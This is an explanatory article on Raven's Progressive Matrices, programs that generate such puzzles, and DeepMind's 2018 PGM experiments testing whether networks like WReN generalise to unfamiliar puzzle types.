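# Do deep networks trained on generated Raven-style puzzles generalise to new reasoning problems?

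## Raven's matrices and the first convolutional networks trained on them

Raven's Progressive Matrices are a family of non-verbal intelligence tests. Each item shows a pattern with a piece missing, most often a 3 × 3 grid of small drawings with the bottom-right cell empty, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from a handful of options. Psychologists have given the tests to schoolchildren, soldiers, patients and students since the 1930s. Since 2017 computer scientists have written programs that generate such puzzles by the tens of thousands or by the million, trained deep neural networks on them, and tested the networks on new puzzles. A network can do well on the new puzzles because it has learned something like reasoning, or because they closely resemble the ones it was trained on. Most of the experiments in this field are designed to distinguish between these two explanations.

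### The test and what it measures

John C. Raven built the first version of his matrices in the mid-1930s and reported it in 1936. He made it for a study with the geneticist Lionel Penrose of how heredity and environment contribute to intellectual disability. In *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Yang and Kunda (2023) attribute the format to the practical needs of that study. Raven had to test parents and children of all ages at home, at school and at work. Some could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions, so the items had to make sense without words.

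The Standard Progressive Matrices was published in 1938 with 60 hand-drawn items in five sets of twelve. The items get harder within each set and from one set to the next. Items in the first two sets show either a single picture with a piece cut out or a 2 × 2 grid, and offer six options. The 3 × 3 grids with eight options start in the third set. A Coloured version for young children and an Advanced version for able adults followed in 1947.

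Raven had studied with the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a single general ability, *g*. Spearman distinguished two components of *g*. In *The Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Raven's son, also John Raven (2000), describes the first, eductive ability, as the ability to make meaning out of confusion, and the second, reproductive ability, as the ability to absorb and recall explicit information. The matrices target the first, and a vocabulary test that Raven wrote alongside them targets the second. The main evidence that the matrices work is that, of all the tests that use a single type of question, they correlate best with the rest. That evidence comes from people, in whom these abilities go together, so it has no bearing on a program built only to solve matrices.

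When psychologists give the test, the administrator shows which option is correct on the first items but, as Yang and Kunda stress, never explains why. The test measures whether people can work out what sort of pattern to look for. The easy early items prepare test-takers for the harder ones, but this practice amounts to a few dozen puzzles at most.

### Five rules

Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, found that five kinds of rule cover almost all the items in the Advanced version of Raven's matrices, even though the items look varied.

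| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A value stays the same across the row and changes from row to row | Grey shapes in the top row, black shapes in the next |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | A value goes up or down from each picture to the next | One square, two squares, three squares |
| Figure addition or subtraction | Adding the second picture to the first, or taking it away, gives the third | A vertical line, a horizontal line, then a cross |
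| Distribution of three values | Every row holds the same three values, in any order | One circle, one square and one triangle per row |
| Distribution of two values | An element occurs in two pictures of the row and is missing from the other | A dot in the first and third pictures only |

The last rule is also called exclusive-or (XOR), the name that the makers of later datasets prefer. An element belongs in the third picture if exactly one of the first two pictures contains it.

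An item can combine several rules, which is a large part of what makes some items hard. Carpenter and colleagues had 12 students solve 34 items on a screen while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. The students got 31% wrong on average, and the number of rules in an item (leaving out constant ones) accounted for 57% of the variance in error rates between items. The students compared neighbouring pictures in pairs, scanned the same row repeatedly, and named one rule at a time, with several seconds between rules. In a separate group of 45 students, errors on the matrices correlated at 0.77 with errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle that requires the player to keep a stack of sub-goals in mind. For people, much of the difficulty seems to lie in keeping track of rules and sub-goals. A network that takes in the whole puzzle in one pass doesn't have to do this, so there is no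 reason to expect the same items to be hard for it.

### A puzzle with two rules

Here is a small matrix puzzle, with the pictures written out as words. All the shapes are black and of the same size.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 circle | 2 squares | 3 triangles |
| Middle row | 2 triangles | 3 circles | 4 squares |
| Bottom row | 3 squares | 4 triangles | ? |

The number of shapes rises by one at each step. The top row goes one, two, three and the middle row two, three, four, so the bottom row, which starts three, four, should end in five. The top row has a circle, a square and a triangle, and the middle row has the same three in a different order. The bottom row already has squares and triangles, which leaves circles. All the shapes are black and the same size, so the missing picture is five black circles of that size.

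Suppose the eight answer options are five circles, five squares, five triangles, five stars, two circles, three circles, four circles and six circles. A solver who has found only the number rule still has four options left, and one who has found only the shape rule has five. Finding both rules leaves one option.

Five circles is the right answer because it follows from the simplest rule that fits the grid, which is that the number rises by one at each step. Four circles would follow from the same rule with an exception for the last step of the bottom row, where the number would stay the same. No picture in the grid supports that exception, though none contradicts it either, since the only picture that could is the missing one. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out that the test never defines what makes a choice appropriate, so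 a clever enough person can find a reason for any option, and in practice the right answer is the one with the simplest justification. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, call this Occam's razor and describe the right answer as the one that follows from a minimal set of rules.

A puzzle can have more than one simple explanation. In the puzzle above, the number also rises by one down each column, so a solver who uses the columns also gets five. Carpenter and colleagues describe a row of arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock, which can be read as either a steady rotation by 120 degrees or a distribution of three values. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the simple explanations lead to the same missing picture.

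The right answer is easier to define when a program generates the puzzle. It is the one that fits the rules the program used, and solving the puzzle means recovering those rules. In training, a network is rewarded for agreeing with the program, but its score can't show whether it did so by finding the simplest explanation or in some other way.

### What a convolutional network is

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Here its input is the brightness of every pixel in the puzzle, and its output is a score for each answer option. A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images. It slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the picture. At every position of a 3 × 3 filter, the network multiplies each of the nine weights by the pixel underneath and adds up the results. If the filter's left column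 holds −1s, the middle column 0s and the right column 1s, the sum is large wherever dark pixels on the left meet bright pixels on the right, so the filter detects one sort of vertical edge. The network learns its filter weights in training. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, shows how early layers detect simple features and later layers detect more complex ones.

This is practical because the same filter is applied across the whole picture. Another textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), explains that the network can therefore detect a feature wherever it appears and needs far fewer weights. For an 80 × 80 pixel picture, a unit connected separately to each pixel needs 6,400 weights, while a 3 × 3 filter needs nine weights and a constant.

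Training requires labelled examples, here puzzles that come with the number of the correct option. The weights start out random. For each puzzle the network produces eight scores, which the softmax formula converts into eight probabilities that add up to one. The loss, which measures how badly the network did, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option. It is 2.08 if the network gives all eight options equal probability, and 0.11 if the network gives the correct option 90%. The training program then works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over successive batches of puzzles until the loss stops falling.

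Like Raven's administrator, the training program points to the correct option without giving the reason, but it may do this a million times rather than for an item or two. The design of a plain convolutional network builds in some knowledge about pictures, such as that a triangle is the same triangle in any corner of the image, but none about rules. Nothing in the design makes an increase in number and an increase in size two cases of one idea, so a network can only learn to treat them that way from the examples.

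### Why sixty items will not do, and how programs make more

Of Raven's 60 standard items, 36 are 3 × 3 grids. Each grid has eight answer options, so its correct answer carries three bits of information, and all 36 answers carry 108 bits. Even a small network has many thousands of weights, so it could fit those answers in many ways that have nothing to do with the rules. Małkiński and Mańdziuk doubt that the original items would be enough to train even simple statistical models. Writing more items by hand is slow, and Yang, Sanyal and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems*, cite an estimate that up to half of newly written items fail test publishers' checks.

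Since a short list of rules lies behind the items, one can make new matrices by choosing the rules first and then drawing pictures that follow them. In 1986 Lutz Hornke and Michael Habon did this without a computer. They gave university students a step-by-step procedure with a fixed menu of choices, and the students produced 648 matrices.

A modern generator follows similar steps. It first samples the rules, for example "progression on number" and "distribution of three on type", and then samples values that obey them, such as one, two, three for the top row. It keeps the remaining attributes constant or varies them at random as a distraction, in which case it must make sure that the random values don't form a pattern of their own. Then it renders everything as pixels. Finally, it makes the wrong answers, usually by altering the right one.

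The two rules of the puzzle above can produce about 259 million different matrices, all of which are in an obvious sense the same puzzle. This count assumes seven shapes, ten sizes, ten shades of grey and up to nine objects per picture. Each row can start with any number of objects from one to seven, which gives 343 combinations over three rows. There are 35 ways to choose three shapes out of seven and 216 ways to order them in the three rows. Each puzzle uses a single size and a single shade, which gives another 100 combinations.

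Laura Matzen and colleagues produced the first widely known program for generating Raven-style matrices, the Sandia matrix generation software, in 2010. They wrote it for psychologists who needed more test items, well before anybody wanted to train networks on them. Yang and colleagues describe two types of matrix that it makes, both modelled on Raven's Standard test. In transformation problems, the shape, shading, orientation, size or number of the elements changes along rows, columns or diagonals. In logic problems, the program overlays elements and combines them by AND, OR or XOR. It makes wrong answers by copying a picture from the grid, altering the correct answer or another wrong one, mixing features from the grid, or adding features that occur nowhere in it. Human volunteers tried 840 of the generated items and found them about as hard as Raven's. Małkiński and Mańdziuk add that this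 held for items with one or two rules, and that generated items with more rules were generally harder than the originals.

In 2015 Wang and Su, in *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices*, expressed the rules in formal logic. In their general formula, the three values of some attribute stand in the same relation in every row. They sort the possible relations by how the pictures in a row depend on one another. In a unary relation each picture determines the next, as in a progression. In a binary relation two pictures together determine the third, as in XOR. In a ternary relation the three pictures make up a fixed set, as with the circle, square and triangle above. Their program generated each puzzle in less than four milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

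They also set three conditions for a valid puzzle. The grid must follow at least one rule, exactly one option may satisfy all the rules, and a solver who misses any rule must be left with more than one option. To meet the last condition, the program makes each wrong answer by changing the correct one so that it breaks a single rule. The eight options in the puzzle above follow this design.

Wang and Su had 24 people each solve 30 items from Raven's Advanced test and 30 generated ones, then compared the error rates. These were close enough to pass a test of equivalence, with a margin of about 9 percentage points for items with one rule, 14 for items with two and 24 for items with three. The study supports the claim that simple generated puzzles are about as hard as Raven's, but because the margin for three rules is generous, it supports rather little about the complicated ones. Other writers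 often repeat the abstract's phrase that the generated puzzles were "statistically indistinguishable" from real ones. The phrase refers to the error rates, as nobody asked the participants to guess which puzzles came from a machine. Wang and Su also found several Advanced items that their program could not produce, because it lacked the transformations behind them.

### How to read a network's score

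Random guessing gets 12.5% of puzzles right when there are eight options, and would get 16.7% right on the six-option items of the Standard test.

A network can score above chance without using the grid. In the worked puzzle, five of the eight options show circles and four show five shapes, while no other shape or number occurs more than once. Someone who has never seen the grid can pick the most common shape and the most common number, and will get five circles. Options generated this way force anyone using the grid to find every rule, but they also reveal the answer to anyone who ignores it. RAVEN, a 2019 dataset, generated its options the same way, and the consequences took some time to emerge. To check for this problem, researchers train a context-blind model, which sees the answer options but not the grid. If it scores well above chance, the options give away information about the answer.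 Barrett and colleagues ran this check on PGM, the large dataset they published in 2018, and their context-blind model scored 22.4%, which indicates a modest leak.

An in-distribution test uses new puzzles from the same generator with the same settings. For example, a network might train on matrices with one to nine black or grey shapes, then be tested on new matrices of the same kind. Even when no test puzzle exactly matches a training puzzle, each one closely resembles millions that the generator could have drawn for training.

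An out-of-distribution test uses puzzles that deliberately differ from the training puzzles. Barrett and colleagues give the example of testing whether a network has learned the general concept of "steadily increasing". One could train it on puzzles in which the number or size of the shapes increases, then test it on puzzles in which only the darkness of their colour does. The network should succeed if it has learned the general concept, and fail if it has learned separate rules for number and size. A milder test keeps the same attribute but changes its values, for example by training on the lighter half of the grey scale and testing on the darker half. In-distribution scores cannot distinguish a network that has learned the concept from one that has learned separate rules, because both do well.

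### Hoshen and Werman's "IQ of Neural Networks"

Programs that solve Raven's puzzles are much older than the convolutional networks trained on them. Carpenter and colleagues wrote two, one to match the median student in their sample and one to match the best. Most early programs reasoned over symbolic descriptions that people had prepared from the pictures. In 2017 Hoshen and Werman, in *IQ of Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network directly on raw pixels.

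Hoshen and Werman's convolutional network took a sequence of pictures and generated the next one. The patterns involved rotation, reflection, colour, size and shape. For example, if an arrow pointed up, then right, then down, the next picture should show it pointing left. Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey also includes the network among systems that score each answer option and choose the highest. Hoshen and Werman reported that it solved all these types of problem and scored within the top 5% of human performance.

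That figure is easy to over-interpret. A person's percentile on an intelligence test is meaningful because the person has had little or no practice with the items. Coaching makes the percentile less meaningful, and it is a known problem with Raven's test; the publisher released parallel versions in 1998 partly because the items had become too well known. A network trained on generated puzzles and then tested on the same kinds of pattern is as thoroughly coached as a test-taker can be. Barrett and colleagues gave no human baseline for their own networks because they thought such an unequal comparison would mislead.

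The task was also narrower than Raven's, because Hoshen and Werman's network completed single rows or columns rather than whole matrices. The bottom row of the worked puzzle, for example, has three squares and then four triangles. From that row alone, one can guess that five of something comes next, but not that they should be circles. The two rows above are needed to show that each row contains one of each shape. A solver also needs complete rows to discover an XOR rule. In Wang and Su's terms, a series of pictures is good for testing unary relations such as rotation, reflection and growth, in which each picture determines the next. Binary and ternary relations, which make up a good part of Raven's harder items, need the grid.

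Hoshen and Werman also did not test their network on puzzles that differed substantially from its training set. Their in-distribution result leaves open whether a network that had learned to continue a rotation of squares could continue a rotation of a figure that was not in its training data.

A year later, Barrett and colleagues trained this type of network on complete matrices. Theirs had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and they trained it on 1.2 million puzzles from PGM. On new puzzles from the same generator settings, it chose the right option 33.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for chance. The context-blind model, a larger network, had reached 22.4% without the grid, so about half of the margin over guessing could be gained from the answer options alone.

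## The PGM experiment of 2018: a million training puzzles and eight generalisation tests

The plain convolutional network that scored 33.0% was the weakest of the five networks that Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained on whole puzzles. They asked whether any neural network could learn to solve difficult matrix puzzles, given plenty of them to train on, and how well such a network would cope with test puzzles that differed from the training puzzles in a way the team had chosen. Hoshen and Werman had studied an easier form of the first question but not the second.

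People who take Raven's test bring useful everyday knowledge to it. In a post announcing the work, Barrett and colleagues give the example of someone who learns what a progression is by watching plants grow or interest build up in a bank account, and can then spot one in a row of pictures. The team could not give a network this kind of experience, so they studied transfer from one set of puzzles to another. They built a dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), in which they could control exactly what the two sets had in common.

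### Puzzles as sets of triples

The team controls the puzzles through a notation that describes each puzzle's content as a set of triples of the form [rule, object, attribute]. The objects are foreground shapes and background lines. The attributes are size, type, colour, position and number. The rules are progression, XOR, OR, AND and consistent union (also called distribution of three values). In this notation, the earlier puzzle with circles, squares and triangles is {[progression, shape, number], [consistent union, shape, type]}.

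The three logical rules determine the third picture in a row or column from what appears in the first two. Under OR it contains whatever appears in either, under AND whatever appears in both, and under XOR whatever appears in exactly one. Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, show a puzzle built on [AND, shape, position]. The third picture of each row has a shape only where the first two both have one, and it doesn't matter which shape it is.

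| Object and attribute | Possible values | Rules that can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Shape size | 10 sizes | All five |
| Shape colour | 10 shades of grey | All five |
| Shape type | Circle, triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon, octagon, star | All five |
| Shape number | 0 to 9 | Progression, consistent union |
| Shape position | 9 places in the picture | XOR, OR, AND |
| Line colour | 10 shades of grey | All five |
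| Line type | Vertical, horizontal, two diagonals, diamond, circle | All except progression |

The last column adds up to 29 possible triples. This is fewer than the 50 combinations of five rules, two objects and five attributes because lines have no size, number or position here, and a few other combinations, such as a progression on line type, make no sense.

Each puzzle contains one to four triples, with an average of 1.37 according to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, so well over half have a single rule. No puzzle has rules for both number and position, because the positions of the shapes determine how many there are.

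### How the generator makes a puzzle

PGM's generator follows the usual four steps. It samples the triples, picks values that obey them, fills in the attributes that no rule governs, and draws the pixels. In a puzzle with [progression, shape, number] and [XOR, line, type], the three pictures in a row might contain one, two and three shapes. If the first picture also has a vertical line and the second has a vertical and a diagonal line, the third has only the diagonal line.

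No rule governs the size, type and colour of the shapes or the colour of the lines in this example. The generator can keep these attributes constant or let them vary at random as distractors. Raven's harder items also contain distractors, and solvers must discover that some of the changes are irrelevant. One of the team's illustrations has a single rule, consistent union on the colour of the shapes, while the number and type of the shapes and the colour and type of the lines all vary as distractors.

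Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the team gave no details of how it made the seven wrong options for each puzzle. The context-blind network's scores give some idea of how much the options reveal about the right answer. The network scored 22.4% overall, 30.1% on puzzles with a single OR rule and 15.7% on puzzles with a single progression, so the amount revealed depends on the type of puzzle.

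### Eight ways to separate training from testing

The team produced the dataset in eight versions, or regimes, which differ in how the test puzzles relate to the training puzzles. Each regime has 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles, for about 11.4 million puzzles in all. Training adjusts the network's weights using only the training puzzles. The experimenters use the validation puzzles to choose training settings, such as the size of these adjustments, and to decide when to stop, then use the test puzzles once at the end. The validation puzzles always come from the same generator settings as the training puzzles, so they measure how well the network does on new puzzles of a familiar kind.

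The neutral regime is the in-distribution test, and its test puzzles come from the same settings as the training puzzles. Any of the 29 triples can appear in both sets, and only the pictures are new. For example, a network might train on many puzzles with a progression in the number of shapes, then be tested on others of the same kind with different shapes in different places.

Two regimes change the values of colour and size. In the interpolation regime, training puzzles use every second value and test puzzles use the values in between. With the ten greys numbered in order, the shapes in a training puzzle might go from shade 2 to 4 to 6, and those in a test puzzle from 3 to 5 to 7. In the extrapolation regime, training puzzles use the lower half of the values and test puzzles use the upper half, so a network trained on dark shapes might have to find a progression among light ones. Every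 test puzzle in both regimes has a rule on colour or size, so the network has to handle the new values. The interpolation regime also includes a little extrapolation, because when ten values alternate between training and testing, one test value always falls just outside the trained range.

In two other regimes every triple occurs in training, but certain combinations don't. There are 400 pairs of triples that can share a puzzle, and the held-out triple pairs regime reserves 40 of them for testing. Suppose that one of the 40 is [progression, shape, number] with [XOR, line, type]. Some training puzzles then have the progression and others have the XOR rule, but none has both. The held-out attribute pairs regime is stricter, because it holds out pairs of attributes whatever the rules on them. Suppose that shape size and line type form one of the four pairs reserved for testing, out of 20. A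 training puzzle can have a rule on one or the other, and every test puzzle built on this pair has rules on both. (The definition in the 2018 paper has "and" where it needs "or"; the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has the correct version.)

The held-out triples regime excludes seven of the 29 triples from training. The team picked them at random, taking one from each row of the table above. If [progression, shape, size] is among the seven, the training puzzles may include progressions in the number or colour of shapes, and XOR, OR, AND and consistent union on their size, but no shapes that grow from picture to picture. Every test puzzle contains at least one of the seven.

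The last two regimes hold out every rule on one attribute. In the shape-colour regime, the training puzzles contain shapes in all the greys, and some contain rules on the colour of lines, but the colour of the shapes never follows a rule. A test puzzle might have shapes that get lighter along each row. In the line-type regime, the types of line never follow a rule in training, while a test puzzle might require combining the lines of two pictures by OR. With distractors switched on in the shape-colour regime, the shapes' colours vary at random through a million training puzzles, so a network does best to ignore them, but the test puzzles require it to use them.

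### The Wild Relation Network

The team designed a network for the puzzles, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), named after Mary Wild, who worked on the matrices with her husband John Raven. WReN's central component is the Relation Network, which Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) developed in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* to answer questions about how objects in a scene relate, such as whether two are the same size.

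WReN scores one answer option at a time. A small convolutional network with four layers turns each of the eight context panels into an embedding, which is a list of 256 numbers that represents the picture, and does the same with the option. Each embedding includes a label for the panel's place in the grid, with the option in the empty corner. A second network, g, takes two embeddings and produces a list of 512 numbers describing how they compare. It does this for every pair among the nine panels. WReN adds up all the lists, and a third network, f, turns the total into a single score:

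sₖ = f( Σ g(y, z) )

Here sₖ is the score of option k. The sum runs over all pairs y and z from the set {x₁, …, x₈, cₖ}, where x₁ to x₈ are the embeddings of the context panels and cₖ is the embedding of the option. WReN repeats the calculation for all eight options, converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, and chooses the option with the highest probability.

Nine panels make 81 ordered pairs, counting each panel paired with itself. Sixty-four of these involve only context panels and are the same whichever option is in the corner, so the scores differ because of the other 17.

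Because WReN uses one function g for all pairs, it learns a comparison once, from examples of every pair, much as a convolutional network applies one learned filter across the whole picture. Santoro and colleagues point out that a fully connected network, which receives all the objects at once, would have to learn the same comparison again for every pair. The place labels are necessary because a sum is the same in any order. Without them, shuffling the context panels would destroy the puzzle but leave the scores unchanged.

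The design has no step that combines three panels directly. All the rules except progression relate three panels at once, so f has to recover those relations from a sum of pairwise comparisons. That may be why XOR was the hardest rule for WReN. Jahrens and Martinetz later found that extra rounds of comparison helped mainly on XOR puzzles.

### Scores on familiar puzzles

The team compared WReN with four other networks in the neutral regime, and with the context-blind one.

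| Network | What it receives | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Context-blind ResNet-50 | The eight answer options only | 22.4% |
| Convolutional network | All 16 pictures at once, stacked | 33.0% |
| LSTM | The 16 pictures one after another | 35.8% |
| ResNet-50 | All 16 pictures at once, stacked | 42.0% |
| Wild-ResNet | The grid with one option at a time | 48.0% |
| WReN | The grid with one option at a time, compared in pairs | 62.6% |

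ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network designed to recognise objects in photographs. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory of it. The stacked networks overlay the 16 pictures like transparencies, so each filter in the first layer combines the same small patch of all 16. This arrangement is poorly suited to detecting that the third picture in a row has one more square than the second if the squares are in different corners.

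The Wild-ResNet scores each option separately, as WReN does, but does not explicitly compare pairs, so it was used to test the effect of separate scoring alone. Scoring the options separately raised ResNet's accuracy from 42.0% to 48.0%, still 14.6 points below WReN. Barrett and colleagues concluded that separate scoring could not explain WReN's lead and that a network's design makes a critical difference to whether it can learn this kind of task.

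These scores depend on how the networks were trained as well as on their designs. Jahrens and Martinetz kept WReN's design and changed only the method of discouraging overfitting. They penalised large weights instead of switching off units at random, and the neutral score rose from 62.6% to 82.3%. A six-point difference between two of the 2018 networks is therefore weak evidence that one design is better. WReN's lead of almost 30 points over the plain convolutional network is stronger evidence, especially since Barrett and colleagues searched over settings for each network separately and kept the ones with the best validation results.

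WReN's accuracy on puzzles with a single rule depended on what the rule governed. It got 80.1% right when the rule was on number and 77.3% when it was on position, but only 26.4% when it was on size. It got 78.3% right when the rule was on lines and 46.2% when it was on shapes. The team thought the network had trouble detecting small differences in size but could easily detect a missing line or an extra shape. If so, many of its mistakes were mistakes of perception. The ten sizes of shape are hard to tell apart in a picture 80 pixels wide that may contain nine shapes.

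WReN's accuracy also varied with the number of rules in a puzzle. It solved 68.5% of puzzles with one rule, 51.1% with two, 44.5% with three and 48.4% with four. The students Carpenter and colleagues tested made more errors as the number of rules increased, but WReN did so only up to three rules. The PGM team's explanation is that a fourth rule makes a puzzle more complex but also provides more evidence for the right answer.

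WReN scored 62.6% on the neutral test puzzles with distractors and 78.3% without them. The rules are the same in both cases, so the 15.7-point difference comes from irrelevant changes in the puzzles. In *Abstract Reasoning with Distracting Features*, Zheng, Zha and Wei (2019) found that their own network's accuracy kept falling as they added more distracting attributes. They also found that the order in which the network saw different categories of training puzzle made little difference without distractors but a large one with them. Their explanation is that distractors lead a learner to false hypotheses, which it needs counter-evidence to reject.

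### Scores by regime

The team tested only two networks in all eight regimes, WReN and the context-blind one. The gap in the table is the validation score minus the test score, in percentage points.

| Regime | Validation | Test | Gap | Context-blind test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0% | 62.6% | 0.4 | 22.4% |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% | 14.6 | 18.4% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% | 19.5 | 12.7% |
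| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% | 22.0 | 15.0% |
| Held-out triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 44.4 | 11.6% |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5% | 14.4% | 45.1 | 14.4% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1% | 12.5% | 46.6 | 12.5% |
| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% | 52.1 | 14.1% |

Barrett and colleagues warn against ranking the regimes by test score, because their test puzzles may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to generalisation. WReN scored higher in the interpolation regime than in the neutral regime, but colour and size have half as many values in the interpolation regime, which makes all its puzzles simpler, and the validation score was 79.0%. In the held-out attribute pairs regime, every puzzle has at least two rules, and WReN got fewer than half of the validation puzzles right.

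The gap between validation and test scores is a better measure because it compares the network with itself. The validation score measures performance on new puzzles of the kind the network trained on, so the drop to the test score is mostly the effect of the change in puzzles. WReN's test scores on held-out attribute pairs and held-out triples were close, at 27.2% and 19.0%, but they were 19.5 and 44.4 points below its validation scores. It did badly on attribute pairs largely because those puzzles are hard, and on triples because it couldn't handle rules it had not seen in that form.

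The gap between validation and test scores is also an imperfect measure of generalisation, because the test puzzles may be inherently harder. In the shape-colour regime, for instance, every test puzzle has a rule on the colour of shapes, and WReN did poorly on shape rules even after training on them. That can explain only part of the drop, though, since WReN solved 58.9% of the puzzles with a single colour rule in the neutral regime. The gap also depends on the validation score, because a network that scores higher in validation has more accuracy to lose.

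To correct for this, we can calculate how much of its margin over chance the network kept between validation and test. For interpolation, WReN scored 66.5 points above chance in validation and 51.9 points above in testing, so it kept 78% of its margin. It kept 57% on held-out triple pairs and 43% on held-out attribute pairs. The share then drops steeply, to 13% for held-out triples, 8% for extrapolation, 4% for line-type and nothing for shape-colour. Extrapolation is the worst regime by the gap between validation and test scores, while shape-colour is the worst by the share of the margin kept. The regimes that WReN could partly handle are the same by either measure.

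On held-out line-type and held-out shape-colour, WReN scored exactly the same as a context-blind network, which never received the grid. On held-out triples it scored 19.0%, well above the context-blind 11.6%, so the grid helped somewhat there. The team concluded that WReN could combine familiar triples in new ways but was much less able to work out an unfamiliar triple from familiar parts. If it had learned "progression" and "size" as separate ideas, [progression, shape, size] should have been easy.

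When the team announced the work, it gave a stricter example, in which a network trains on progressions only in the colour of lines and is tested on progressions in the size of shapes. The held-out triples regime is more lenient, because 22 of the 29 triples remain in training and a rule missing on one attribute usually appears on others. WReN still lost most of its advantage over guessing in this regime.

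Extrapolation may be a different kind of failure. Its puzzles have the same triples as the interpolation puzzles, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that WReN may have failed to perceive inputs outside its training range. A convolutional network whose filters have adapted to dark shapes may produce meaningless embeddings for pale ones, and correct reasoning about those embeddings would not help. This explanation can't cover the shape-colour regime, because all the shades appear in its training puzzles. There, the convolutional layers may have stopped passing on the colour of shapes because they never needed it. We can't tell from the scores in either regime whether the part of the network that compares panels had learned a general rule, because the necessary information may never have reached it.

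### Training the network to name the rules

In the experiments described so far, the network learned only from being told which option was correct. The team also tried auxiliary training, in which the network had to name the rules of each training puzzle as well as choose the answer. They hoped this would lead it to form internal representations that carry over to new puzzles.

The naming takes the form of a string of twelve zeros and ones, which the team calls a meta-target. The places stand, in order, for shape, line, colour, number, position, size, type, progression, XOR, OR, AND and consistent union. The triple [progression, shape, number] becomes 100100010000, and [XOR, line, type] becomes 010000101000. For a puzzle with both, a place holds a one if either string has a one there, which gives 110100111000. The network produces twelve estimates along with its answer, and the training program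 minimises a combined loss:

total loss = answer loss + β × meta-target loss

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and the team used 10 for auxiliary training. The network uses the rule labels only during training, so in the test it receives only the pictures, as before.

The string doesn't record which rule goes with which attribute. A puzzle with a progression on shape size and XOR on shape type has the same string, 100001111000, as one with XOR on shape size and a progression on shape type. The network therefore learns from the labels which objects, attributes and rules a puzzle contains, but it has to work out for itself how they are combined.

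| Regime | Test, ordinary training | Test, auxiliary training | Validation, auxiliary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6% | 76.9% | 77.2% |
| Interpolation | 64.4% | 67.4% | 92.3% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2% | 51.7% | 73.4% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9% | 56.3% | 74.5% |
| Held-out triples | 19.0% | 20.1% | 80.0% |
| Held-out line-type | 14.4% | 16.4% | 78.1% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |
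| Extrapolation | 17.2% | 15.5% | 93.6% |

WReN's validation scores, which measure performance on familiar kinds of puzzle, rose sharply in every regime. Its score on new combinations of familiar triples also rose sharply, and its score on held-out attribute pairs nearly doubled. Barrett and colleagues take this as a sign that requiring the network to express the rules as separate symbols helps it recombine what it has learned.

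The other regimes benefited little or not at all. On interpolation, WReN's test score rose by three points, although its validation score rose by thirteen. It improved by two points or less on held-out triples, line-type and shape-colour, and did slightly worse on extrapolation. The gap between validation and test scores on extrapolation grew from 52.1 to 78.1 points, almost entirely because the validation score rose. The labels may even have done some harm with the held-out attributes. In the shape-colour regime, the training labels never include a rule on the colour of shapes, so they reinforce the evidence from the pictures that shape colour doesn't matter.

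Auxiliary training also let the team check what the network had detected. In the neutral regime, WReN chose the right answer 87.4% of the time when it had named the rules correctly and 34.8% of the time when it had not. Given the overall score of 76.9%, this implies that it named the rules correctly in about 80% of the puzzles. The gap was largest for the type of rule, where WReN solved 86.8% of the puzzles when it identified the type correctly and 32.1% when it did not. The figures were 79.5% and 49.0% for the attribute, and 78.2% and 62.2% for whether shapes were involved.

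These numbers fit the idea that the network solves a puzzle by recognising its rule, but they don't prove it, because on an easy puzzle the network is more likely both to name the rule and to pick the right option. An experiment that changed the network's internal estimate of the rule and found that its answer changed too would be stronger evidence. WReN did answer more accurately when its twelve estimates were further from 50%, so its certainty about the rules was a fair guide to whether its answer was right.

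### What the team concluded

Barrett and colleagues concluded that neural networks can learn abstract reasoning, with important caveats. WReN could often detect logical operations and progressions in raw pixels and apply them to new pictures. Its performance depended heavily on the network's design and on whether it was trained to name the rules. In their announcement, they warned against universal conclusions about whether neural networks generalise, because the same network had done well in some regimes and very poorly in others.

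WReN had trained on a small number of rules, in hundreds of thousands of very similar examples, and Barrett and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that it solved the puzzles as successful human solvers do. They were almost sure that anyone who had learned to use XOR on line colours could also use it on shape colours. After training on XOR with line colours, WReN scored at chance on puzzles with rules on shape colour. But the team thought people's ability to generalise was limited too. Someone who has mastered XOR for colours may be unsure what it would mean for sizes, and in their view such limits make Raven's test good at telling people apart.

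The team gave no human baseline because it did not think people and networks could be compared on equal terms. In its informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while people without preparation often failed to answer all the questions. Results varied so widely that it is difficult to say what human score a network should have to match. The team also published 18 sample puzzles, redrawn with four clearly different sizes and shades instead of ten so that people could tell them apart.

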